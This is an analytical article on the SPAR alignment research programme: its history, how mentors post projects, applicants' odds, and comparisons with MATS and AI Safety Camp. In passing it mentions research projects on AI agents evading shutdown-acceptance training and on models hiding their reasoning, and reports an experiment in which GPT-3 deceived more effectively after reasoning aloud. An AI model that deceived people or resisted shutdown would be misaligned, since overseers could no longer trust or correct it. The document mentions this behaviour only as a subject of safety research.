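# The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR): applying to projects that mentors have posted

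## What SPAR is and why it was built around mentors' projects

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote research programme on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. A researcher, called the mentor, publishes a description of a project, and people apply to that project. The mentor picks a team from the applicants, and the team members, called mentees, work on the project for three months. Each three-month run, called a round, has its own mentors, projects and applications. It ends with Demo Day, an online event where teams present their work to AI safety organisations. Alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, was the programme's original subject and is now one of several.

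According to SPAR's website, mentees commit 5 to 20 hours a week, so a full round takes roughly 65 to 260 hours. The programme is open to undergraduates, graduate students and mid-career professionals. Mentors often look for a technical background, such as machine learning, mathematics or biology, or policy-relevant knowledge, such as law or economics. Some projects require particular skills, but SPAR does not require prior research experience, and many mentees start with none. Under SPAR's spring 2026 terms, mentors spend 2 to 10 hours a week on supervision.

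Under the terms on an older version of SPAR's website, the programme paid neither mentors nor mentees. Stipends were still only under consideration in 2026, according to *Head of SPAR*, a job advert from Kairos, the non-profit that now runs the programme. Projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000, but only for research expenses such as computing time.

Two other programmes offer newcomers a similar route into the field. MATS (2026) is a full-time fellowship that runs for ten weeks in autumn 2026. Fellows apply to a stream (a mentor or group of mentors) and receive $5,000 a month plus housing. In AI Safety Camp, a project lead proposes a project and works on it with a team. The latest window for applying to join a team is 13 to 29 November 2026, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

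### The first round

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS), a club at the University of California, Berkeley, ran the first round of SPAR in spring 2023. BASIS (2023) described it a few months later while recruiting mentors for the second round. The name and much of the design came from Stanford AI Alignment, which had its own Supervised Program in Alignment Research and shared its materials. The Berkeley students also took ideas from a programme at OxAI Safety Hub.

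Student groups had widely copied AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, but technically strong students who finished it had no equally standard next step. BASIS proposed research as that step because many of the strongest students were more interested in it than in other kinds of programme, the work might be useful in itself, and a finished project gives some indication of who could do alignment research later. The club also believed a successful university group should produce alignment researchers who would not otherwise have become alignment researchers. People in the field call this a counterfactual effect, meaning the difference a programme made compared with what would have happened without it.

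Other university groups had already tried small research programmes. They generally reported that their organisers had too little time and that they struggled to find researchers to mentor and oversee the projects. BASIS thought a single administration serving many universities could ease both problems. One team would handle all the applications, and a larger pool of applicants would give mentors a better choice of mentees.

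SPAR also needed mentors. The students guessed that many researchers had "implementation-ready" ideas, developed enough for someone to start work on, and would welcome a simple way to direct a team of students on them. Graduate students were an obvious source of mentors. SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, set a very high bar for its mentors, and well-established alignment researchers usually headed its streams. BASIS argued that a graduate student or someone who had been through MATS could guide a team of undergraduates perfectly well if they had an exciting idea and were willing to mentor. More senior people might also join, since SPAR let mentors decide how many mentees to take, how to interview them and how selective to be.

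Having mentors bring the projects makes sense when a few organisers want to run many of them. A student club can advertise a dozen projects and forward the applications much more easily than it can invent a dozen good research questions or judge whether a team has made progress on them. A mentor who proposed the question already understands it and wants the answer, which gives a busy researcher a reason to turn up every week. The drawback for mentees is that they work on a question somebody else chose.

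The guess about supply held up in the first round, when twelve researchers offered about a dozen projects. 38 people took part, 17 of them from Berkeley. Four of the researchers were affiliated with SERI MATS, three with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, three with the research non-profit FAR AI, and one each with the non-profit Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic. Leon Lang, then at the University of Amsterdam, offered a project on AI agents that evade training meant to make them accept being switched off. Erik Jenner of Berkeley wanted a literature review on abstractions of computations. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered work on open-source software rather than a research question, so that students could practise the engineering that research depends on. Participants who knew little about AI safety also had to enrol in the club's student-led course.

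The organisers prepared in some haste, starting about a month before the semester. One of them had expected three to five projects, and a single person did most of the work. They had decided not to apply for funding, so they could not immediately reimburse teams for computing costs. Once under way, the projects needed little of the organisers' attention, whereas at Oxford the organisers took a more active part in assigning tasks. BASIS thought this saved the organisers time but had the drawback of giving them less chance to notice which projects were going off track.

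The organizers wrote this account of one round to attract more mentors. It is good evidence that researchers would offer projects and that a very small team could administer them. It is much weaker evidence on the aim the students cared about most, because BASIS had no comparison group and a few months is too short to tell who has become a researcher, let alone who would have become one anyway.

### Growth under Kairos

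SPAR expanded beyond Berkeley in fall 2023, when groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organised the second round together. They took students from around the world and ran two waves of applications to fit different university calendars. The first wave had 18 projects, most of them in alignment. For the second, SPAR asked for more work on governance and engineering.

Kairos, a non-profit started in mid-2024 to bring more people into AI safety, gave SPAR a permanent home. At its launch, Kairos described SPAR as being on its fifth iteration. Kairos has run the programme since the spring 2025 round, as SPAR told prospective mentors in November 2024. SPAR advertised 46 projects for that round. In an early job advert, Kairos wrote that the programme had over 150 participants and over 40 mentors.

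SPAR grew quickly after that. For fall 2025, SPAR (2025) offered more than 80 projects and planned for over 200 mentees. Once the round was under way, Kairos counted 309 mentees in 55 countries. For spring 2026, SPAR listed more than 130 projects, and the number of mentees passed 400. During selection for fall 2026, Kairos (2026) expected to accept "well over 500" mentees from an applicant pool that had more than doubled in six months.

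Kairos also reports that SPAR has quintupled in size since Kairos took it over. In the published numbers, growth from the first Kairos round to the fall 2026 forecast is closer to three- or fourfold, so the baseline is presumably the last round before the takeover. The number of posted projects may also exceed the number that run, because a mentor who finds no suitable applicant may take nobody. The spring 2025 Demo Day featured "40+" projects, according to SPAR (2025), compared with 46 offered at the start of the round.

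The size of a team has hardly changed. Dividing mentees by projects gives a little over three in spring 2023, about the same in spring 2025, just under four in fall 2025 and about three in spring 2026. SPAR has grown by adding mentors, who each bring a research question and the time to supervise work on it, which is what the Berkeley students meant when they called the model scalable. This also explains how Kairos, which had three employees in January 2026, could run a round for more than 400 people the following month. Kairos describes its strategy in those years as building programmes with a low marginal cost per participant. Its own cost is low because mentors supervise for free and mentees do the work.

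SPAR says its bar for mentors stayed the same between fall 2025 and spring 2026, while the number of projects rose by about half. The bar is research experience at the level of a late PhD student or a former MATS fellow, close to what BASIS argued for in 2023. Junior graduate students and MATS fellows may propose only projects closely related to their existing research, while more senior researchers can propose anything within SPAR's scope. Undergraduates can mentor only in exceptional cases. The spring 2026 mentors included people from Google DeepMind, RAND, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and MIT, some of them in a personal capacity.

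The subject matter has spread well beyond the name. More than 30 of the fall 2025 projects were on AI policy. In spring 2026 SPAR opened the programme to any project on making the arrival of transformative AI go well, and biosecurity came in for the first time. The list for that round had roughly:

- 58 projects on alignment, on evaluating models and on controlling them
- 45 on policy and governance, from international agreements to the regulation of computing power
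- 21 on security, including how to stop the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- 18 on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs
- 11 on biosecurity
- 7 on the philosophy of AI and 6 on the welfare of AI systems

These add up to well over the total, so some projects evidently fall under more than one heading. The biosecurity projects must have some prospect of helping against biological attacks that AI makes possible. SPAR typically turns down anything that needs a laboratory, because everyone works remotely.

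SPAR sets the outer limits and screens the mentors, but the mix of projects, including the 45 in policy and 11 in biosecurity, depends on what researchers choose to propose. The proposals are public, so outsiders can use the list as a rough guide to what researchers want done. Garg did this in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), using the projects and streams of SPAR, MATS, AI Safety Camp and a fourth programme, Pivotal. Garg, who had spent months applying for such positions, mostly without success, calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". Applicants can take a posted project as one that a mentor thinks is worth three months of a small team's time, but that may not work.

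In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to cover two years of all its work. That work includes SPAR, support for university groups, a series of short in-person workshops, a residency for people in non-research roles and a planned incubator for new organisations. Kairos has not said how much of the money will go to SPAR. By the time of the announcement, its staff had grown from three to twelve, and it aimed to reach eighteen by the end of the year.

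Kairos plans to expand SPAR and provide more support at the same time. It has hired a new head for the programme, intends to stop economising on costs such as computing, and wants to employ research managers, who help keep a project on course without directing its science. The first research managers are meant for newer and less experienced mentors. This partly addresses a problem BASIS noticed in the first round, when organisers could not see which projects were in trouble. Kairos did not promise stipends in the announcement.

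In the same announcement, Kairos argues that the field's biggest shortage is no longer of researchers but of generalists, people who can start and run things. It has held this view since April 2026, and several of its new programmes follow from it. Kairos still wants SPAR to grow, and it has become more optimistic about early-career people in general. It now thinks the most promising of them start having an impact within five to nine months, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. Both estimates are Kairos's own impressions, and for SPAR they concern perhaps the top tenth of mentees.

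Readers of the version that Kairos (2026) posted on LessWrong, a discussion site, were mostly enthusiastic, with some reservations. One warned against growing too fast, and another thought Kairos was taking on too much. A third asked how it would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. Somebody who runs a university AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for applicants who care about making AI go well. They argued that even training one person who ends up making AI more powerful for each one who makes it safer would probably be worth it, because far fewer people work on safety. The questioner was unpersuaded. If AI progress at its present speed needs nine researchers making AI more powerful for every one making it safer, they argued, a shortage of safety researchers could be what limits progress, and training equal numbers of both might speed it up. Neither cited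 figures on where Kairos's trainees end up.

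## How projects are posted and how mentors choose applicants

Each round of SPAR opens with mentor applications, about three months before the research starts. For spring 2026, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentors could apply from 5 November to 5 December and heard back on 15 December. Mentees could apply from 17 December to 14 January and heard back in the first week of February. The research ran from 16 February to 16 May.

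### What mentors propose

Mentors apply with a proposal for a three-month project. More senior mentors can choose its subject more freely, and SPAR wants anyone who is not a graduate student, academic, MATS fellow or AI lab professional to have "legible credentials" for the particular project. SPAR presumably relies on track records because it has little time for anything else. In spring 2026, it had ten days between the mentors' deadline and its decisions, and it listed 137 projects.

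SPAR does not require mentors to have experience supervising people, so a mentee can be among the first their mentor has supervised. In its call for fall 2025 mentors, SPAR promised guidance to anyone who had never mentored before.

The project has to fit into three months of part-time work, with a team the mentor feels able to supervise. It also needs a clear theory of change, which explains how the results would help reduce catastrophic risks from AI. For a spring 2026 project on the world's supply of AI chips, Aidan O'Gara of Oxford explained in one sentence that countries that want to check compliance with an AI agreement need to know where the chips are. People also have to be able to do the work remotely. This can include biology projects, such as Katherine Stansifer's at SecureBio, which uses computational methods to look for virus-like sequences in genetic data.

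Mentors can run a project together, and one mentor can run several if they can give each the supervision they promised. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted at least three projects in spring 2026, all on verifying international agreements about AI.

### From the listing to a decision

Each posted project has a title, the mentor's name and affiliation, a summary and some topic tags. The summaries on SPAR's spring 2026 list differ a lot in how much of the project they specify. Wen Xing of MATS wanted to know whether models that hide their reasoning are being deceptive or just following instructions, and described the experiment. The team would tell a model to hide something harmless, then tell it to hide something harmful, and see whether it complied less often. Katja Grace of AI Impacts offered data from four surveys of AI experts and asked mentees to find patterns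 in it. Tony Wang of MIT wrote a single sentence asking for work on a method for solving a published challenge.

Applicants fill in a general form and then answer each mentor's questions. One application can cover several projects. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells applicants to name the tools, models and papers they know instead of claiming "ML experience". If a mentor's question calls for an experiment, a good answer explains the reason for it, what data the applicant expects, how to interpret them and how the result would help AI safety. This asks a lot of newcomers, but it lets applicants without publications show that they can think about research.

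Most mentors start reading applications before the deadline. On an earlier version of its website, SPAR told mentors that they would get an online table of their applicants early in the application period and could begin interviewing at once. Popular projects fill quickly, so SPAR advises people to apply early. A few fall 2025 projects started ahead of the round, and SPAR warned that their mentors would focus on applications from the first two weeks.

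In the first round, BASIS let mentors see applicants from Berkeley before the other applicants, which gives a rough idea of how much reading order can matter. Mentors accepted 17 of the 34 Berkeley applicants (50%) and 21 of the 62 others (34%). The organisers acknowledged that the arrangement had favoured their own students, but it may not explain the whole gap, since many of the mentors worked nearby.

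After reading the answers, mentors may interview the applicants they like. They choose whom to take and how many, and they can take nobody and cancel the project. SPAR has set no strict limit on team size, but it advises mentors not to take more people than they can properly supervise. SPAR's staff advertise the project, handle the administration and advise mentors on managing applications, but they do not draw up the shortlists. SPAR also does not formally limit how many projects a mentee can join, though it said on its earlier website that an organiser would check in with anyone whose projects totalled more than 30 hours a week.

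Leaving the choice to mentors makes sense because they know what the work requires and have to work with the people they choose. It also means that applicants aren't judged by a common standard. A mentor who needs an economist will turn down an excellent programmer, so a rejection may be very weak evidence of an applicant's ability. SPAR makes this point too, and adds that mentors often have more strong applicants than places.

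Mentors want their projects to move forward, so they have a reason to prefer people who can already do the work over beginners who would learn the most from it. SPAR does not require research experience, but it tells applicants that it is always an advantage. In the first round, BASIS found that successful applicants tended to have good research experience in machine learning. SPAR recommends that technical applicants without research experience replicate published papers and work through ARENA, a curriculum of practical machine-learning exercises. It tells policy applicants to build up writing samples, perhaps by starting a blog or choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper.

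### The odds of getting a place

Demand is uneven. In fall 2025 the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. The average team that round had just under four mentees. If both projects had taken four people, the first would have accepted fewer than 2% of its applicants and the second 80%. Well-known mentors and prestigious organisations attract the most applicants, so SPAR suggests also applying to some less obvious projects. It marks these with a "Fewer applications" badge, but warns that the badge can attract more applicants. Waiting to see which projects get the badge also makes it harder to follow the advice to apply early.

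SPAR also recommends applying to many projects. It reports that in fall 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place on at least one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

These figures allow a rough estimate of a single application's chance of success. Suppose every application has the same chance of success, *p*, and the results are independent. The chance that *n* applications all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one place is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. SPAR gives only ranges for *n*, so the third column below uses the midpoint of each range and the last column uses its two ends.

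| Projects applied to | Got a place | Chance per application, at the midpoint | Chance per application, at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 9% (*n* = 1.5) | 13% to 7% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 5% (*n* = 4) | 7% to 4% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 5% (*n* = 8) | 6% to 4% |

Using the midpoint of each range of application counts, people who applied to only one or two projects did better per application than those who applied to more. If everyone had their 9% chance per application, eight applications would lead to a place 52% of the time, compared with the 33% that SPAR reports for people who submitted six to ten.

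I would not read much into that drop, because it depends on the midpoints. If most people in the three groups sent two, three and six applications respectively, the chance per application is 6% or 7% in each.

The formula's assumption that outcomes are independent is also doubtful, because every mentor is assessing the same person, with the same background and skills. SPAR says that mentors evaluate each application independently, so a rejection from one does not count against the applicant with another. Even so, someone rejected by one mentor is probably more likely than average to be rejected by the next. Extra applications then add less than the formula predicts, even if the applicant prepares the eighth as carefully as the first.

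The figures indicate that people who apply to more projects are more likely to get a place, but not how much of this is due to the extra applications. People who send eight may be more motivated or better prepared, or have skills that suit more of the projects, and some of them would have done well with two. To separate these effects, SPAR would need to compare people of similar strength who sent different numbers of applications.

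Another application probably helps an applicant at least a little, since each one goes to a mentor who might say yes. The advice to apply to more projects works less well for applicants as a group, because mentors have limited time to supervise. If everybody doubled their applications, there would be about the same number of places and twice as much to read. The main exception is a project that would otherwise have found nobody suitable.

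### How selective SPAR has become

In spring 2023, mentors accepted 38 of 96 applicants, or 40%. For fall 2025, an applicant who blogs as yeedrag put the acceptance rate at around 18%. This is plausible, because SPAR's figures for that round range from 13% to 33%, depending on how many projects people applied to. Kairos counted 309 mentees, so an 18% rate would mean about 1,700 applicants.

For the two rounds since then, Kairos has reported totals for "applications" (2,400 for spring 2026 and 6,000 for fall 2026) without saying whether it counts people or applications to individual projects. It almost certainly counts people. If the 2,400 were applications to individual projects, and each person had sent three, only 800 people would have competed for the roughly 400 places in spring 2026, and half would have got in. That is far above the fall 2025 acceptance rate for even those who applied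 to the most projects. If the 2,400 were people, about 17% got in, which is in line with fall 2025.

If 500 of 6,000 people get places for fall 2026, the acceptance rate will be about 8%. It may be somewhat higher, because Kairos expected to accept "well over" 500. Either way, the chance of getting a place has fallen by roughly half in six months.

A strong applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than that. Kairos says many of the new applications seem weaker, and the number of good ones has grown more slowly. It also says the surge has forced it to get better at automating its screening, but it has not explained whether that includes sorting SPAR's applicants before mentors see them. This matters because mentors are supposed to do the choosing, and a general filter might miss people a mentor might want, particularly those with unusual backgrounds.

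Advice written before the surge is now too optimistic. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) recommends SPAR as the default first research fellowship, citing an acceptance rate of about 20%, compared with about 5% for MATS in summer 2026. That 20% was the fall 2025 figure for people who applied to three to five projects. SPAR may still be much easier to get into than MATS, because acceptance rates also depend on who applies. The roadmap estimates from anecdotal evidence that the median person on a full-time, paid fellowship has one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, or something equivalent.

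### One applicant's experience

Yeedrag applied to SPAR for fall 2025 and to several other programmes around the same time, and recorded the hours they spent applying. They had already spent a summer testing AI systems for weaknesses at an insurance company and been first author of a conference paper on a subject outside AI safety.

One applicant, yeedrag, applied to five SPAR projects, two of which had no questions of their own. The written part took eight hours, and SPAR asked for no references. Two mentors then invited yeedrag to half-hour interviews, each about the project and what yeedrag had written about it, which brought the total to nine hours.

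Applying to MATS took yeedrag 22 hours: four on the general application, thirteen on applications to particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test that involved writing a research proposal. MATS also required two references. The work test came from a mentor whose stream yeedrag had not applied to, and it did not lead to an offer. MATS took longer than SPAR partly because yeedrag went through more stages there, but the written applications alone took seventeen hours, compared with eight for SPAR. Other programmes ask similar general questions, so yeedrag could reuse those answers.

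SPAR then rejected yeedrag from all five projects. Soon afterwards, both mentors who had interviewed yeedrag got in touch to ask about the result and were surprised to hear of the rejections. There had been a misunderstanding about how the selection worked, though yeedrag does not say exactly what it was. After talking to Kairos, yeedrag joined the round.

Two mentors wanted yeedrag, who still got a rejection email, and the mistake was discovered only because the mentors wrote to yeedrag themselves. One case can't show how often this happens, but an applicant who is unexpectedly rejected after a good interview may want to ask the mentor about it.

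## How much the participant decides: SPAR, MATS and AI Safety Camp

The mentor chooses a SPAR project's research question before the mentee joins. SPAR has few rules about the method, the daily tasks, or whether to change course when results are disappointing, so a mentee's freedom in these areas depends mostly on the mentor and on how tightly the mentor has defined the project.

### What a SPAR project leaves open

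Katja Grace's project on SPAR's spring 2026 list specified the data to study, surveys of AI experts, but little else. Mentees look for patterns in the data and publish what they find, so in effect they choose their own questions.

Yogev Bar On of Attestable posted a much narrower project on quantization, which means storing and processing a model's numbers in a less precise form. Checking what an AI system did requires rerunning it and getting the same result, which is easier if the calculations use whole numbers. The team had to make all the matrix multiplications in a running language model use whole numbers, with as little loss of performance as possible. Mentees had to search for a method that worked, but they could not choose the goal or the measure of success.

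Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam also decided the method. Mentees use a structured template to break down scenarios of crises caused by AI and find out what governments, AI companies and infrastructure operators would need to cope.

A few mentors left even the research question partly open. Emilio Barkett of Columbia asked mentees to pick a documented human behaviour and design experiments to see whether language models show it. Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He listed forty candidate ideas about how AI affects people's search for truth. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted several fixed projects and one called "You choose", for people with their own idea, provided it was highly relevant to the work of Scher's team. Such projects are rare, but applicants who want practice in choosing a question can look for them.

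### How SPAR mentors supervise

According to an earlier version of its website, SPAR expected mentors to meet the whole team weekly and each mentee every week or two, and to have a system for tracking tasks. With three mentees, an hour with the team and half an hour with each person comes to two and a half hours a week, which is over SPAR's two-hour minimum. A mentor who commits only two hours would have to see people individually every other week. If the three mentees work ten hours each, the mentor has two hours to supervise thirty hours of work, so mentees make most of the small decisions themselves, whether or not the mentor planned it.

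In spring 2025, SPAR (2025) made a midterm and a final report compulsory. For spring 2026, SPAR told mentors that it requires regular written reports to keep mentees progressing. Writing a report is a good time to ask whether the plan is working. If it isn't, the mentor usually has more say, because the research question is theirs and often belongs to a longer line of work. For example, Georg Lange's spring 2026 project continued one from an earlier round. The earlier team had built AI agents that explain single features inside a language model, and the new team would extend this to whole circuits. A mentee who decided that circuits weren't worth studying would in effect be asking for a different project.

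SPAR's research grants may also favour one method over another. Under the earlier terms, mentors could request money for computing in their own application, before they had a team, so they may have budgeted for a particular approach.

For the spring 2025 Demo Day, SPAR (2025) scheduled an hour for showing projects, an hour of short talks, a 90-minute career fair and prizes. Teams can choose to continue afterwards, and SPAR says many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them. A mentee who stays on knows the subject by then and probably has more say in later work than they had at the start.

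### MATS fellows usually settle the question after they arrive

MATS admits people to a stream, and most of them do not yet have a project. According to MATS (2026), fellows typically scope an independent project with their mentor during the early weeks. The rules on project selection differ between streams, as these three from MATS's autumn 2026 programme show:

- In a stream on tests of defensive cybersecurity: "We will assign the project direction; scholars will have significant tactical freedom."
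- In a biosecurity stream, fellows get "wide latitude" in choosing a project, as long as the mentor agrees to it.
- In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, fellows get "~1 week to derisk and trial projects before submitting their preferences".

The cybersecurity arrangement is close to an ordinary SPAR project, since the mentors set the direction and fellows work out how to pursue it. The biosecurity mentor gives fellows far more freedom but less help with the details. They meet twice a week for half an hour to discuss strategy, and the mentor does not debug code.

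In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. MATS described the summer 2026 pitch session as including dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. Fellows start on their assigned projects in the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and the main decision-maker on key milestones. Fellows therefore have a real say in which question they work on, but the mentor has most of the control over whether the project later changes direction.

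Some mentors allow more time to choose a problem. In a London stream on theoretical mathematics, MATS fellows try several and should be working almost entirely on one by the third week.

Trying out problems full-time for two weeks takes 80 hours, which would fill eight of the thirteen weeks in a SPAR round for a mentee working ten hours a week. Even the Anthropic stream's trial week would take that mentee four weeks. MATS fellows have time for this because they work 40 hours a week and receive a stipend, and some stay much longer than the main programme.

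Scher's team at MIRI posted mostly fixed questions in SPAR, but it also runs a full-time, eight-week fellowship. According to MIRI's *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, fellows spend the first week picking a project from a list or designing their own. Since the same team uses both arrangements, the difference probably reflects the hours available more than a belief about how people should learn research. The team also uses the fellowship to find people to hire, which gives it another reason to see what fellows choose.

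MATS fellows also get more support. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with research strategy, stalled work and coordination. MATS's summer 2026 programme had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, while SPAR had about three mentees per project in spring 2026. For autumn 2026, MATS gave each fellow meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing on top of the stipend.

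Fellows usually submit a research plan midway through and present their work at the end. They can then apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work. About three-quarters of fellows continue, and the extension makes up roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in MATS. MATS expects them to work with high autonomy during the extension. Comparing SPAR with only the first ten or twelve weeks of MATS therefore leaves out the period when fellows decide most for themselves.

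### How AI Safety Camp came to use project leads

AI Safety Camp is closer to SPAR. For its 2026 edition, it first invited people to propose projects, then opened applications to join the project teams. Each project lead chose their own team and had to spend at least ten hours a week on the camp as an active participant.

According to organisers Linda and Remmelt's call for the 2024 AI Safety Camp, the lead does research like everyone else, tracks milestones and chooses a new direction when things go wrong. A coordinator arranges meetings and checks on people's tasks, though the lead may do this too. Everyone else works at least five hours a week. A SPAR mentor can also put in ten hours, but doesn't have to. Somebody doing the research will probably notice a failing experiment sooner than a supervisor who hears about it once a week.

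The camp's organisers put most of their effort into the proposals. For 2026, they guaranteed a call to everyone who applied to be a lead by 28 September, and gave applicants until 19 October to improve their plans. Former leads and a few other people also commented on the plans. The organisers then judged the revised proposal, so an applicant with a good idea and a poor plan could fix it first. In 2024, the organisers described themselves as "just there at the start", and the lead is largely on their own once the research begins.

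Team members' freedom also varies at AI Safety Camp. Jonathan Kallay's 2026 project there aimed to give consumers more influence over AI companies. It would begin with safety scorecards, but the participants would negotiate the actual plan together. Justin Shenk and Joel Christoph each posted similar projects to both the camp and SPAR's spring 2026 round. Shenk's were about detecting how far ahead a language model is planning, and Christoph's were about markets in permits for the computing power used to train AI. For someone applying to work with either of them, the choice of mentor may matter more than the choice of programme.

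AI Safety Camp gave participants more say over the research question in its early years. In the original plan, *AI Safety Research Camp*, participants would propose projects, expert advisers would help refine them, and everyone would then split into groups. For the first camp, the organisers asked accepted applicants which topics they preferred and formed five teams around the most popular ones. A later virtual edition with six teams still brought collaborators together to "discuss and decide on a concrete research proposal".

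By 2023, AI Safety Camp had changed to offering projects it had selected in advance, and each lead made the final decision on who could join. The published summaries from that edition's fourteen teams name research leads (AI Safety Camp, 2023). The change may mean that newcomers found it hard to agree on a good question in a few weeks, but it is weak evidence for that, because organisers might also prefer project leads just to save work.

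| | SPAR | MATS | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question | Mentor | Usually mentor and fellow together | Project lead, with organisers' advice |
| When | Before mentees apply | Usually in the first weeks | Before team members apply |
| Hours a week | 5–20 | 40 | At least 10 for leads; at least 5 for team members in 2024 |
| Pay | None as of mid-2026 | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | No funds for stipends when the 2026 call opened |
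| Supervision | Mentor, 2–10 hours a week | Mentor, at least an hour a week, plus a research manager | Project lead, who also does the research |

### What a newcomer gains from a ready-made question

The most obvious benefit of posted projects is that they save time. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, a software engineer describes joining an early MATS round shortly before the release of GPT-4. The engineer's mentor, Owain Evans, had a series of projects planned, but they weren't "shovel-ready" when the fellows arrived. While they waited, the engineer and another fellow tested whether GPT-3, an early language model, deceived more effectively if it first wrote out its reasoning. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish it, in case it helped make AI more capable.

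The engineer disagreed but accepted the decision, and says it made them less inclined to start things on their own. They didn't get much done in the programme. They blame this partly on the late start and partly on themselves, for applying to almost any mentor who might take them and then spending too long on mathematics instead of using their engineering skills.

This kind of delay is less likely at SPAR, because mentors have to post projects months in advance and so must already have a question that fits into three months. A posted project can still need preparation that the mentor hasn't done, but in two idle weeks a SPAR mentee would lose 10 to 40 hours and a MATS fellow 80. The account is also one person's experience of a programme that has since grown and changed a great deal.

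The engineer's later experience is more informative about freedom. They applied to MATS again, this time to study the inner workings of neural networks, and spent the first week of a two-week trial following a teammate's idea. When the teammate suggested they work separately, the engineer didn't know what to do and gave up after a couple of days. They had already accepted six months of funding for a project in the same area with Joseph Bloom, and struggled there too. Things improved when Bloom began giving them engineering tasks that would otherwise have had to wait. The engineer could do these well, and this sped up Bloom's research.

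Someone with good technical skills but little research experience can evidently be much more useful when another person defines the work. The engineer also concluded that the whole area was a poor fit, which careful scoping would not have fixed. A three-month part-time project would have been a cheaper way to find that out than six months of funding.

Ready-made questions also make better use of supervisors. Mentors supervise without pay, but SPAR offers them help with their own research. If every mentee brought a different question, a mentor would have to learn about each one before being able to help much, and would get less out of supervising. Scher's "You choose" project is a sensible compromise because the mentee can propose the question, as long as Scher's team cares about it.

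### What a newcomer gives up

SPAR mentees get little practice in choosing problems, which is a large part of an independent researcher's work. Much of this skill is hard to put into words, so people tend to learn it by watching someone who has it and then trying it themselves. But mentees usually join after the mentor has chosen the question, so they don't see which ideas the mentor rejected or why.

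This matters less for a beginner, who may not yet know enough to choose well. Completing a project teaches them what a few people can do in three months, and they still have to decide which experiment to run next or when to abandon a method. Mentors could also make up for some of the loss by spending an hour explaining what else they considered. The loss is greater for someone who has completed a project or two. They might do better with one of SPAR's open projects, a MATS stream that lets fellows pitch projects, or leading a team at AI Safety Camp.

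Mentees learn from small decisions only if they get useful feedback on them. A mentor who corrects every mistake immediately gives mentees little chance to notice mistakes themselves, while one who waits too long can let them waste half the round. With two hours of supervision a week, waiting too long seems the more likely problem.

Depending on one mentor is also a risk, as the MATS engineer's unpublished experiment shows. Both MATS fellows and SPAR mentees can face this, though a mentor sometimes has good reason to stop something. The more common risk is that the mentor is too busy or the mentor's idea turns out to be bad. Some SPAR projects have several mentors (one in spring 2026 listed four), and the Anthropic stream at MATS adds co-mentors to some projects. A SPAR mentee can also join more than one project, but this leaves less time for each.

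SPAR's mentors may also be fairly new to mentoring. In 2025, SPAR presented the programme to junior mentors as a chance to test whether leading research suited them, so mentor and mentee may both be trying out their roles. Mentors who are junior graduate students have to stay close to their existing research, so they should at least know the subject. A late PhD student may also have more patience for a beginner's technical problems than a senior researcher who offers only strategic advice. AI Safety Camp sets a lower bar in one respect, since one year of a PhD is enough to qualify as a lead, but it gives applicants more help with their plans.

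A project can also go wrong without anyone outside it noticing, so BASIS wanted to follow later rounds more closely and help teams correct course. Compulsory reports are one response, but someone has to read them and act, and a struggling team can make its progress sound better than it is.

Kairos has been hiring people to do this. *Contractor, Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, a job advert from late 2025, described a part-time post that included one-to-one meetings with participants. *SPAR Research Manager*, an advert from June 2026, described a much larger role. Research managers would check in regularly with mentors, help them scope projects, have brief individual conversations with mentees, and follow up when midterm feedback pointed to a problem. They would also run monthly events and help organise Demo Day. In another advert that month, Kairos acknowledged that SPAR needed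 more staff time than it had.

This will probably catch some failing projects, but it won't give SPAR the level of support that MATS has. Kairos expected the new head of SPAR to manage at least two people within a year. If two research managers split 500 mentees between them, each would need more than 80 hours, or two full working weeks, to talk to each of their mentees once for 20 minutes. They could do that once or twice in a round, but not weekly. Kairos's decision to focus on newer and less experienced mentors makes sense, because their projects probably need the most help. On the other projects, mentees who think the work has stalled will usually have to raise it themselves with their mentor or SPAR's staff.

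## What participants went on to do

What SPAR teams published is easier to find out than what their members did next. SPAR says on its website that most projects lead to a published paper or a preprint (a paper posted online without waiting for peer review), with mentees among the authors. It also says that ICML and NeurIPS, two of the top machine-learning conferences, have accepted SPAR research. During the fall 2025 round, Kairos counted more than 50 publications in total.

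Whether 50 publications counts as "most" depends on how many projects had finished. SPAR offered about a dozen projects in spring 2023, at least 18 in fall 2023 and about 45 in spring 2025. If every publication came from a different project, 50 would be two-thirds of those 75. But SPAR also ran rounds in 2024, and it doesn't seem to have published the number of projects in them. The total was probably more than 25, given the size of the rounds before and after. If so, fewer than half of the finished projects had led to one of the 50 publications.

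SPAR may still turn out to be right. Teams from spring 2025 had only had a few months to write up their work, and the fall 2025 projects were still running. But some projects may have produced two papers. A list of every past project and its outcome would settle the question.

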